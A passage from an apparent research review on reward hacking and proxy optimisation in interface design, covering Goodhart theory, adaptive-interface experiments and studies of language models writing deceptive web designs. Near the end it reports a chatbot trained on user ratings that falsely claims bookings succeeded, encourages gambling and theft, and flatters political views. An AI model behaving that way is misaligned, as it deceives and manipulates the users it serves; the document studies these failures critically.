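The result is much more restrictive when the optimiser can randomise. Suppose three dialogs have true values of 0, 5 and 6 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 6 (invented again). Both measures rank the dialogs in the same order. Showing the worst dialog to half the readers and the best to the other half averages 3 on both measures. Showing everyone the middle dialog scores only 1 on the proxy but 5 on true value, so the optimiser would choose the mixture even though it is worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all randomised policies, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: a constant, which gives the optimiser nothing to improve, and a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that already score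 well on the proxy doesn't help.

Bandits randomise while they learn, but most sites eventually keep one version. When the choice is from a finite list of options, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. In the dialog example, a check that gives 1 for equal buttons with nothing ticked in advance, and 0 otherwise, never contradicts the ranking by comprehension, although it gives A and B the same score. However, the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the team doesn't have. A longer list also gives more chances for a reversal. Four dialogs make 6 pairs and the site's original 96 make 4,560, and one reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable.

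Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a good dialog with a low proxy score as a failure, even though an optimiser is unlikely to select it. A hackable proxy may also never cause harm in practice.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often an optimiser does run into the problem. They built small artificial worlds in which an agent moves around a grid, avoids a cliff, descends a tree or jumps between states at random. For each world they drew a random true reward R₀ and a second random reward R₁, then blended the two:

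Rₜ = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the blend goes from a perfect proxy to an unrelated one. The study trained agents on ten blends at a time, increasing the optimisation pressure λ to move them from near-random behaviour towards the best policy for the proxy. The main measure, the normalised drop height, is the highest true reward reached along the way minus the true reward at full pressure, with true reward scaled so that the worst possible is 0 and the best is 1.

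The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In most other cases, more optimisation did no harm. The percentage depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it is not an estimate of how often interfaces will go wrong. The patterns are more informative. When the proxy was further from the true reward, drops began earlier and were larger (a correlation of 0.29 for size). Drops were also slightly larger for agents that planned further ahead, which fits the worry about a reinforcement learner that plans a campaign of banners, but that correlation was only 0.07. The number of states made no clear difference.

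They explain this geometrically. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Rewards are linear on this solid, so each has a single direction in which it rises fastest.

With one request and three dialogs, the solid is a triangle. In this example, the dialogs are B and C from the table and an invented dialog E, a page of legal text that takes 15 seconds and that 10% of people understand. Each corner represents showing one dialog to everyone, and the centre represents showing each dialog to a third of readers. At the centre, the average time is 8 seconds and comprehension is 38%.

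The quickest way to raise speed from there is to move readers from E, most of them to C and the rest to B. Comprehension rises too, because almost nobody understood E. When E's share reaches zero, the path hits an edge of the triangle, with 43% of readers seeing B and 57% seeing C. The average time is now 4.3 seconds and comprehension is 49%. The only way to go faster is to follow the edge by moving readers from B to C, and comprehension falls to 31%. The normalised drop height is 0.29.

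Larger problems have many more faces. The path turns at each face it hits, and any turn can start to lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the steepest path, each new stretch gains proxy reward no faster than the one before. The path therefore points less and less in the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues. A fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is smaller.

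### Early stopping and worst-case training

This geometry leads to a stopping rule for designers who know that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most θ. They track how much proxy reward the optimiser gains per unit of distance, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate. They stop when this fraction falls below sin θ, because the true reward could then be falling, given what they know.

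In the triangle, the angle between speed and comprehension is about 55°, so the threshold is 0.82. The rate is at its full value of 1 on the first stretch of the path but drops to 0.24 along the edge, so the rule stops the search at the corner, where comprehension is 49%. This avoids the fall to 31%, but showing everyone B would have given 74%. Early stopping can only choose a point on the path the proxy sets, which never goes near B.

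In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but the average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type of world. Karwowski and colleagues describe this loss as somewhat surprising. It occurs because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even though most of the others might still be rising. They recommend the rule where avoiding a fall matters more than achieving a high reward.

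Their worst-case training searches all policies, rather than those along one path, for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. In practice, it rewards the part of the occupancy measure that lies along the proxy's direction and penalises the part at right angles to it, more heavily when θ is larger.

Both methods need a correct value for θ. If the designers in the triangle example believed that the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.17 and the search would continue to C. Early stopping can do as badly as unrestricted optimisation if the bound is too small, whereas a bound that is too large only makes it stop too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. They also sketch a procedure that stops, gets better information about the true reward, corrects the proxy and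 continues. This procedure is similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's periodic revision, and it reaches the best policy if the information keeps improving.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar view from information theory. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But however little information designers can supply, some proxy improves on the present state if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, so a team still has to find them.

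### Starting from the designs already in use

Using an angle to describe how good a proxy is has a problem, because the angle gives every possible behaviour equal weight. Across the original four dialogs, the angle between speed and comprehension is about 156°, which makes speed a very poor proxy from the start. But a team that had tried only dialogs A and B would have seen the two measures rise together, and people usually trust a proxy because it worked for the designs they already had.

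*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for a website could be its current practice. A measure qualifies as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This avoids the strictness of Skalse and colleagues' definition, since a measure can qualify even if it is badly wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely produces.

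A high correlation doesn't make a proxy safe to maximise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can produce three replies.

| Reply | How often the model produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between quality and proxy score is about 0.88, which most teams would be very happy with, but the reply with the highest proxy score has the lowest quality. That reply is too rare to affect the correlation much.

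Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy that grows as the new policy moves away from the base policy. They prove that this gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst of all the true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Their guarantee is

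gain in true reward ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here P is the number of standard deviations by which the new policy's average proxy score exceeds the base policy's, and the gain is in standard deviations of the true reward. The term χ² measures the distance between the two policies. For a single choice, it is the sum of (new share)² / (old share) over all the options, minus 1 from the total.

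For a model that always gives reply 3, χ² is 1/0.02 − 1 = 49. The formula allows a loss of up to 2.19 standard deviations, which equals the actual loss in this example. For a model that always gives reply 1, χ² is 1.04, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.70. Maximising the raw proxy selects the worst reply, and the penalty for moving away from the original model's usual replies reverses that choice.

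Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated settings, including traffic control, a pandemic and blood-sugar management. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. However, they had to try several values of r in each setting, and they say there is currently no principled way to choose one. They chose values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar.

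The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the base policy sometimes produces. If the news site has never shown C or D, the penalty for showing them is infinite and the optimiser stays with A and B. That is the right outcome here, but the same penalty would block a new dialog better than both. The penalty is poorly suited to a language model that writes new dialogs, because nearly every candidate would be one the site had never shown. To use the method, a team would have to describe dialogs by shared features, such as length or the number of clicks to refuse, and those features might not capture a new trick.

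### The size of the gap

None of these results can show how much respect a real interface loses when a team optimises it for speed. Each depends on an input that the theory does not supply: the angle θ, the correlation r, the minimum of an omitted attribute or the frequency of extreme errors. A team can only estimate these inputs by measuring the target value on at least some designs.

The dialog example has the same weakness, since its figures already assume the fall. If C had 80% comprehension and 5% reversals, the search could safely go on to three seconds, and stopping at B would miss an improvement. The mathematics doesn't make 31% more likely than 80%, because comprehension depends on what people do when they see an extra click.

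The models also mostly treat the true reward as fixed while the optimiser works, but readers change. Someone who has seen a hundred ticked boxes may handle the next one differently. The example also uses comprehension to stand for respect, although comprehension is only one part of respect.

A small sample would be enough to detect a gap as large as the invented one. With 50 quiz answers per dialog, the 43-point difference between 74% and 31% would have a standard error of about 9 points. Detecting a 3-point gap would take thousands of answers per dialog, and an optimiser that makes many small changes could produce a large gap through steps of that size.

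## Laboratory experiments with algorithms that adapt interfaces

In a laboratory, researchers can give the same person an optimised interface and an ordinary one, then ask about both. They have done this with trip planners, course catalogues and menus, and run similar experiments online with games. Most of these studies set out to show that an algorithm could improve an interface at all, so they measured speed, satisfaction or engagement rather than respect.

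### One agent for each student

Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces*, trained a separate reinforcement learning agent for each of 33 master's students in computer science in Valencia. Each agent could change a trip planner and a course catalogue by rearranging items into a list or a grid, changing the font size, showing more or less detail, switching the colour theme, and turning a navigation list into a drop-down menu.

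The reward had two parts. The main part came from a model that predicts engagement from behaviour, which the team had trained on records of 25 people using an online shop. The other part came from the student's own preferences, which the team collected beforehand using 64 video clips, each about four seconds long, of an interface going through a series of changes. The students compared clips in pairs and chose the one they preferred for usability and looks. They made 8,356 choices in all, or about 253 each. A small neural network learned from one student's choices to predict what that student would like, and its predictions raised or lowered the main reward.

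The software used the choices to sort the clips from best to worst. Sorting methods save time by inferring some preferences. If a student prefers clip A to B and B to C, the software can place A above C without having the student compare them. A student with unstable preferences would therefore still get a consistent ranking, and there was no check like van Schaik and Renaud's to reveal the problem.

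Each agent then trained for a million steps without its student. When the students came back, they used one application that their agent adapted and a fixed version of the other. The team varied which application adapted and which version came first. The students planned an imaginary five-day trip on a limited budget and chose as many courses as they could within a separate budget. After each task, they filled in a 31-item engagement questionnaire and a satisfaction questionnaire that covered qualities such as ease of use and consistency.

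| | Adaptive | Fixed | Difference (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.90 | 5.93 | 0.97 (0.74 to 1.20) |
| Engagement, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.18 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.41) |

The gain in satisfaction is large, at about one standard deviation. The gain in engagement is about 0.4 standard deviations, and its interval only just excludes zero.

Comparing each student's ratings of different versions made the results much more precise. After allowing for the version, the application and the order, stable differences between students accounted for 76% of the remaining variation in satisfaction, because some people give higher marks to everything. Live websites usually show each version to different people, so these differences add noise to the comparison. With the variances in this study, such a site would need about four times as many ratings for the same precision.

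### What could explain the gain

Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues attribute the gain to the personal preference models, and they may be right. But they compared the adaptive interface only with a fixed one, so other explanations are possible. The fixed design may have been mediocre, and a better one might have done as well. The students may also have enjoyed having an interface that changed, regardless of how it changed. Each had spent a session teaching the system their tastes and could probably tell which version was adapting, which might have led them to judge it more generously.

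A follow-up study could separate these explanations by giving some students an agent trained on somebody else's preferences. If they were just as satisfied, personal preferences would not be the cause. Another group could use an agent trained only on predicted engagement, to show what the clips added.

Another problem with the engagement questionnaire is that novelty is one of the six things it measures. An interface that keeps rearranging itself could score well on novelty without being more useful. The study reports a single combined score, so it is unclear whether the gain came from novelty or from something like perceived usability.

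The clips are also a limited guide to what people want, because people can reasonably prefer a layout on sight and dislike it after an hour's work. Four seconds is long enough to judge whether a page looks crowded, but too short to discover that the condensed view leaves out a trip's cancellation terms, and someone watching a clip has no trip to book anyway.

The study did not measure respect, comprehension or later regret, and the students had nothing to regret because the trips and courses were imaginary. The agents also had little opportunity to treat anyone badly, since they could change columns and colours but had no consent requests, prices or refuse buttons to tamper with. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the same agent would do with the news site's dialog, where hiding an option would raise the reward. They do show that a team can collect detailed preferences from each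 user and turn them into a reward, and that people notice the difference.

### One experimenter's preferences for everybody

In an earlier experiment, the same team used preferences from the experimenter alone and one general model for all participants. They compared a fixed interface with two adaptive ones, one based on predicted engagement alone and the other also on the experimenter's preferences. Satisfaction and engagement tended to be higher with the version that used human feedback, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that one person's taste did not represent everyone else's.

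That explanation is plausible, but the two experiments don't test it directly. One study can find a significant result and another a non-significant one because their effects differ slightly, or because they used different tasks and numbers of participants. Only an experiment that gave some people a personal model and others the general one could measure what personalisation adds.

If the explanation is correct, it counts against the common practice of designers ranking options themselves to save time. On the news site, a designer ranking consent dialogs would already know where the refuse button was in each one, and so would never experience the confusion that a hidden button causes.

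*A Comparative Study on Reward Models for UI Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues, 2023), the plan for the earlier experiment, used "engagement" in two senses. During training it meant figures from behaviour logs, such as the number of actions and the time taken to finish a task, while during evaluation it meant people's answers to the engagement questionnaire. The two measures could easily disagree, since people who are lost also click a lot. The plan included a check of the log-based figure against the questionnaire. This is good practice, because without it a team could train on one measure and report another under the same name.

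The plan also explains that engagement was chosen because it can affect what people buy. Influencing purchases is a sensible goal for a shop, but not necessarily one its users share.

### Games tuned to keep people playing

Games offered an earlier test of the same methods, since they produce a lot of data and their makers nearly always want people to keep playing. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) provides the clearest evidence that keeping people playing can conflict with a designer's real aim. The study used *Battleship Numberline*, an online game in which schoolchildren practise estimating where numbers belong on a line. In one version, the game names a number and the player clicks where a hidden submarine should be. In another, the player sees a ship and types the number for its position. Bigger targets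 are easier to hit.

Lomas and colleagues found that players stayed longer when a game was easier, although they had expected moderate difficulty to hold players longest, as many theories of motivation predict. They randomly assigned 10,478 game sessions to different versions. Players hit the smallest targets 29% of the time and the largest 63% of the time, and the largest targets led to 34% more attempts and 18% more time spent playing. A second experiment, with 69,642 sessions, added targets so large that the researchers expected players to get bored, but players still stayed longer when the game was easier.

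They then measured learning by how quickly players' estimates improved. Among 1,392 players who made more than 30 attempts with decimals, those with large targets improved more slowly. The sample includes only people who kept playing, which is an obvious weakness, and aiming at a large target may teach a slightly different skill. Still, the experiment measured a proxy diverging from a target value in an interface, whereas the theory in the previous section had to assume such a divergence.

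The first experiment also showed that two reasonable versions of one proxy can rank designs differently. Players made more attempts with the submarine than with the ship (17.0 against 12.2), but spent less time playing (60 seconds against 73), since clicking is quicker than typing. An optimiser would therefore choose the submarine if set to maximise attempts, but the ship if set to maximise time. When Lomas and colleagues combined attempts and time into one score, they found no clear difference between the two designs.

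These experiments assigned versions at random. In *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*, Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016) compared random assignment with bandits in two further experiments on game design. They found that bandits make this kind of design work more efficient, but concluded that people must stay involved to ensure the software optimises the right metric. Judging by the 2013 results, without that involvement a bandit rewarded for playing time could move children towards the biggest targets and record steady success while the children learned more slowly.

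Lomas and colleagues also discuss the argument that bandits are more ethical than ordinary experiments in education because they expose fewer people to poor versions. This depends on what counts as poor. If the metric were playing time, a bandit would withdraw the small targets as the poor version, although players learned faster with them.

In *Designing Engaging Games Using Bayesian Optimization*, Khajah, Roads and colleagues measured engagement more carefully. They paid people to try a game for several minutes, then let them stop or continue without further pay. The optimiser used the unpaid playing time, along with players' guesses about how long other people would play. Measuring only unpaid play rules out money as a reason to continue, but people also keep playing games that they find hard to put down and later wish they had stopped. Asking players the next day whether their time was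 well spent would help to distinguish play they regretted from play they valued.

### Planning around the cost of change

Some researchers have used predicted performance instead of engagement. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner that Todi, Bailly and colleagues built for software menus. It moves and regroups items to make them quicker to find, but it also accounts for the disruption of moving an item whose place the user has already learned.

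Suppose that moving "Export" nearer the top adds a second to each of a user's next four uses and saves half a second on every use after that (these figures are invented). The user will have lost 3.5 seconds after five uses but gained 9 after 30. A planner will therefore move the item only if it calculates far enough ahead and the user is likely to need "Export" enough times.

The planner can't test every sequence of changes on a person, so it simulates them. Starting from the current menu, it picks a promising change, adds random further changes, and uses models of how people search menus to predict the total benefit. Then it passes that prediction back to the first change in the sequence and repeats the process. It decides which change to explore next with the score

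r/n + C√(ln N / n),

where r is the total predicted benefit from a change so far, n is the number of times the planner has explored it, and N is the number of times it has explored the menu that the change starts from. The constant C is 1/√2. The first term favours changes that have looked good and the second favours changes that the planner has hardly tried. If N is 100, a change explored 10 times gets a bonus of 0.48 and one explored 60 times gets 0.20. When the planner finally makes a change, it drops the bonus and takes the one with the best predictions.

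Todi and colleagues used several models of users, including optimistic and pessimistic ones, so a designer can set the planner to be cautious. The planner can also leave the menu unchanged. They report that it outperformed both a fixed menu and one that adapted to how often people clicked each item.

This kind of optimisation is more considerate because it avoids disrupting people's habits for small gains. But it does so because someone included the effort of relearning in the planner's reward. The reward has no similar term for whether a user understands why the menu moved, for example. Todi and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation does not settle what the right objective is.

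A designer could combine several measures. *Learning from Interaction* (2023), a plan for doctoral research, proposes a weighted sum of task time, success rate, emotion read from a webcam, and how well the interface matches stated preferences. This covers more than a single measure, but someone has to choose the weights, and a large enough gain in one term can offset a loss in another. The webcam is also an awkward choice if the aim is respect, because many people would object to a consent dialog that used one to judge how they felt about being tracked.

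### What the algorithms raised and how researchers judged them

The studies differ in whether they judged the finished interface by the measure that the algorithm had been raising.

| Study | What the algorithm tried to raise | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lomas and colleagues (2016) | Engagement with a game | Comparison with random assignment |
| Khajah and colleagues | Unpaid playing time and guesses about other players | The same two measures |
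| Todi and colleagues (2021) | Predicted menu performance, allowing for relearning | Tests with people and in simulation, against two other menus |
| Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) | Predicted engagement | Engagement in simulation |
| The same team's study with one experimenter's preferences | Predicted engagement, adjusted for the experimenter's preferences | Satisfaction and engagement questionnaires |
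| Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) | Predicted engagement, adjusted for each person's preferences | Satisfaction and engagement questionnaires |

A study that uses the same measure for training and evaluation can show that the optimiser works but can't detect proxy gaming. A game that kept people playing through frustration would look like a success. The two studies with questionnaires are better in this respect because their agents never received the answers. If an agent had exploited a flaw in the engagement model, low satisfaction scores might well have revealed it.

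None of these measures would detect a design that misled people without annoying them. The researchers in the Valencia experiment could easily have tested for this by asking students, after the trip-planning task, what their chosen trip cost in total and whether they could cancel it, then comparing the answers between the adaptive and fixed versions. With 33 participants, the test would reveal only a large difference, but that is the kind a team would most need to know about.

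### Whether simulated users can replace people

Reinforcement learning algorithms need far more training than people are willing to take part in. At one interface change a minute, a million training steps would take nearly two years. Researchers therefore train the algorithms on simulated users, which are models that predict what a person would do or feel. How far these models can replace people depends on what they have to predict.

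Physical and perceptual performance is the easiest case because researchers have studied pointing and menu search for decades, and their models predict times well enough to plan with. *Optimizing User Interface Layouts via Gradient Descent* (2020) trained a neural network to predict how long people take on a task and how many errors they make, then adjusted the layout to improve the predicted performance. *Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models* (2026) applies models of the body to virtual reality, where holding up an arm soon becomes tiring.

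Even here extremal Goodhart is a risk, since a layout can have the lowest predicted time only because the network was not trained on anything like it. Planning several changes ahead increases the risk, because each prediction builds on the one before. Todi and colleagues list these accumulating errors and the difficulty of finding a good model among the main obstacles to this approach.

Liao and colleagues' optimiser for virtual-reality keyboards uses simulated typists only for training, before it works with a real one. Unrealistic simulated typists may slow the search, but the final choice of keyboard still depends on the real typist's results. This seems the safest use of simulated users, although it protects only what the real measurements cover.

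Dudley, Jacques and Kristensson (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Interface Feature Design with Bayesian Optimization*, first used online workers to optimise interfaces, including a map search and a virtual-reality version of it, and then simulated users with the fitted model. A model built this way is based on real behaviour on the interface in question, but it has little data on designs unlike those the workers tried.

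Engagement is harder to simulate than speed. The engagement model in the Valencia experiment was trained on data from 25 people using an online shop, but the agents used it to adapt a trip planner and a course catalogue. Opening many pages in a shop may be a sign that someone is enjoying browsing, but in a course catalogue it may mean they are still looking for the fee. The personal preferences may have corrected some of these mistakes, but the study did not test the engagement model separately in the new settings.

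Deception is the most relevant case for respect. *SusBench* inserted common deceptive designs into real consumer websites and compared how people and AI agents responded. Both were especially likely to fall for preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and were better at resisting more obvious tricks. This suggests that an agent could give early warning of deceptive designs, since if it misses a preticked box in a consent dialog, some readers probably will too.

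The agreement between agents and people is only about which tricks work, and an agent can make the same mistake as a person for a different reason. An agent also isn't affected by the outcome, so it can't report whether a reader would have minded. A reader who accepts tracking by mistake may later be annoyed by the adverts or worried about who has the data.

A realistic simulator can also help an optimiser deceive people. If simulated readers fall for the same tricks as real ones, software that maximises their acceptance rate can find the most effective trick before any real person has seen a dialog. The same simulator could be useful if the team scored it differently, for example by telling each simulated reader to refuse tracking and counting how many succeed.

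The news site could run that test on all 96 dialogs overnight. It could also compare the predicted times to refuse and to accept, including for people who navigate by keyboard, and remove dialogs where the two differ widely from the design space. It would still have to ask readers to find out how many want to refuse.

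## Experiments with language models that design interfaces or learn from user ratings

The software in the laboratory studies chose among layouts and colours that researchers had supplied. A language model that writes the interface can add a countdown timer or leave out the refuse button, even if nobody listed either as an option. In some experiments, researchers use the model as a designer and tell it in words which measure to raise. In others, they train a chatbot on users' ratings, which then shape how it treats people.

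### Asking a model for more sales

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to build web pages for an imaginary shoe shop using ChatGPT. Some made a product catalogue and others a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked ChatGPT twice for changes that would lead more customers to choose the shop's own shoe or join the newsletter. They had to use neutral language, such as "we need to get more people to buy our product."

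All 20 sites contained at least one deceptive design from Gray and colleagues' list, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. They included countdown timers, limited-time offers and reviews by invented customers. ChatGPT gave only one caution in the study. According to Fast Company Middle East, it told a participant that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions." This advice concerns the shop's reputation and doesn't mention whether customers want the newsletter.

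Most participants were satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked about the social implications, only four raised concerns, for example about the fake reviews. This suggests that asking whether the person commissioning a design is satisfied is a poor check on how the design treats users. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash suggested that the problem was not specific to ChatGPT.

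However, every participant asked for more sales or sign-ups, so the study can't show whether those requests caused the deceptive designs. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the request. They used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the strongest models in 2025. Each model wrote 15 common components of an online shop, such as a search panel, a basket and a form for cancelling a membership. It wrote each component six times under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,080 across the four models.

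The baseline prompt was a request for a realistic component, with no stated goal. The business prompt added the nine sales and marketing goals, such as maximising the conversion rate. The usability prompt added seven textbook rules of interface design, including clear feedback, efficient task execution and being "satisfying and helpful".

Four people with backgrounds in interaction design labelled the results by hand, and a deceptive design counted only if at least two of them agreed on it. They disagreed a lot at first, so they wrote a handbook with stricter criteria. Their agreement then averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

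| Prompt | Components with a deceptive design | Deceptive designs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 189 of 360 (52.5%) | 294 |
| Business goals | 246 of 360 (68.3%) | 504 |
| Usability rules | 168 of 360 (46.7%) | 263 |

Business goals in the prompt raised the share of components with a deceptive design by about 16 percentage points and the total number of deceptive designs by 71%. The share fell by about 6 points under the usability rules, but this drop was not statistically significant. Even when the prompt named no goal, more than half of the components had a deceptive design, probably because the models learned from websites that are full of such designs.

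All 72 banners advertising deals contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms. None of the models had any traffic data, so these designs appeared before an optimiser had compared any versions. In a system where a language model drafts designs and a bandit chooses between them, the bandit can only choose from the drafts. If a shop asked for ten sign-up forms, the 95.8% rate implies about a two in three chance that all ten would contain a deceptive design, leaving the bandit no alternative to select.

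Search panels (5.6%) and order-tracking pages (6.9%) were mostly fine. The difference seems to be whether the shop wants something the customer may not want to give. Chen and colleagues did not test consent dialogs, but these have more in common with sign-up forms than with search panels.

### What counted as deceptive

The totals depend on a broad definition of deceptive design. Of the 1,061 designs counted as deceptive, 226 used colour to create a feeling, for example by making a button red to convey urgency. Many designers would call that ordinary emphasis, much like the eye-catching colours that the evolutionary search chose for the education site.

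Other findings are harder to dispute. About two-thirds of the membership forms collected personal details without a privacy policy. Some cancellation pages had a button to pause a membership but none to end it. Some pop-up baskets had no way to remove an item.

The annotators also read the model's explanation of each component, because a static page doesn't show when a form would appear. A sign-up form looks ordinary until the model explains that the form has no close button and will cover the page after a customer adds something to the basket. But the explanations also make it harder to compare prompts fairly. A model told to maximise sales may describe a green button as a way to get clicks, while a model given usability rules may describe the same button as easy to see. The annotators could then label two identical buttons differently. Labelling some components without the explanations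 would show how much the explanations affect the labels.

Krauß and colleagues cite an earlier crawl of about 11,000 shopping sites, which found deceptive designs on at least 11.1% of them. This figure is not good evidence that language models are worse than human designers, because a crawler looking for known tricks will miss things that a person finds by studying one form closely, especially when the designer has written down its reasons. A fair comparison would give language models and human designers the same brief and have the same annotators label both sets of designs without knowing who made which.

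### How usability rules can permit steering

Chen and colleagues expected usability rules to discourage deceptive design. A consistency rule, for example, might stop a designer from giving two options unequal buttons. They suggest that the rules had little effect because making a design usable and steering users often involve the same techniques. Some models justified brightly coloured sales banners by citing the rule about high visibility.

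"Efficient" has a similar problem, because a design can only be efficient at a particular task. On the news site, the reader's task is to get to the article and the site's task is to get permission for tracking. A large "Accept" button above a faint "Settings" link is efficient for both, since one click grants permission and opens the article. It is inefficient only for a reader who wants to refuse tracking, and the rule doesn't mention that reader.

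"Satisfying" is no safer as a criterion, because someone who clicks "Accept" and starts reading two seconds later may well be satisfied, particularly if they never find out what they accepted. A model could follow both rules faithfully and still produce a dialog that very few people manage to refuse.

The usability prompt is therefore a proxy too, written in words instead of numbers. It describes qualities that respectful interfaces often have, but does not specify whose choice the interface should protect.

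### Prompts that name values

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tried three prompts that addressed deception more directly. One told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns. Another listed six things the design should not do, such as hiding important information or making an interaction harder than necessary. The last listed twelve human values as design rules, including protecting privacy, ensuring informed consent, supporting autonomy and helping users feel "calm and in control".

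They tested these on six types of component with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the models that had produced the most and the fewest deceptive designs. They compared the results with those for the matching components from the first study. The table gives the number of components with at least one deceptive design.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
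| Baseline | 22 | 17 | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 | 56.9% |
| "Avoid deceptive patterns" | 17 | 18 | 48.6% |
| List of things not to do | 16 | 17 | 45.8% |
| Human values | 11 | 17 | 38.9% |

The values prompt did best, but the differences among the five prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). If the prompts made no difference, chance would produce a spread at least this wide about one time in five. Compared with the baseline alone, the values prompt gave a reduction of 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 31. An experiment would need roughly 165 components per prompt, instead of 72, to have a good chance of detecting a real reduction of that size.

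The two models also responded differently to the values prompt, which the average does not show. Gemini's count halved and DeepSeek's did not change. The Gemini result alone is weak evidence, because with two models and several prompts, one combination is likely to look impressive by chance. But the difference suggests that a team should test a prompt like this on the model it uses.

If the effect is real, it could have a few causes. The models' explanations show them turning values into particular design choices. The rule about informed consent led to a product button that read "View Details" where the model might have written "Buy Now", and the rule about feeling calm led to neutral colours and less cluttered pages. The values prompt also covers more topics than the others, and includes an instruction to disclose what information the site collects, which directly addresses the missing privacy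 policies. Some of the improvement might also come simply from longer instructions, since the values prompt has twelve rules rather than one sentence.

Even so, 28 of the 72 components written under the values prompt had a deceptive design. Nobody tested the components on users, so we don't know whether people understood them better or found it easier to say no.

The models in these studies are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but cheating usually means claiming success without doing what the person asked. A shop owner who asks for more sales and gets a countdown timer has more or less got what they asked for, at the customer's expense. Repeating Chen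 and colleagues' study with current models would be a better test.

### Training a chatbot on ratings

A developer can also train a model on users' reactions, which influences its behaviour much more strongly than a line in a prompt. Thumbs-up ratings are attractive for this because users provide them for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns from such ratings when some users are easily pleased by harmful responses.

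They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. To get a finer score, the researchers averaged over every rating that the simulated user might have given:

score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 10 × p₁₀

where p₁ is the probability that the simulated user would give a 1, and so on. A reply with a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 4 would score 7.

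The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the ones with a thumbs-up and fewer like the ones with a thumbs-down. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the retrained chatbot until the scores stopped rising.

The experiments used four settings, of which a booking assistant was the closest to an ordinary interface. A user asked it to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to dissuade them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit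 New York in that weather, or kept requesting details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling or drinking and hoped to hear that they could carry on, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked about taking medicine from work to sell, the trained chatbot replied that this was "more like a temporary loan".

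A third group of users were unsure whether to try something risky, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them went ahead. This was the least realistic setting, because the simulation assumed that people who took the risk would enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. In the last setting, users asked political questions that revealed their views, and the chatbot learned to agree with those views, however extreme.

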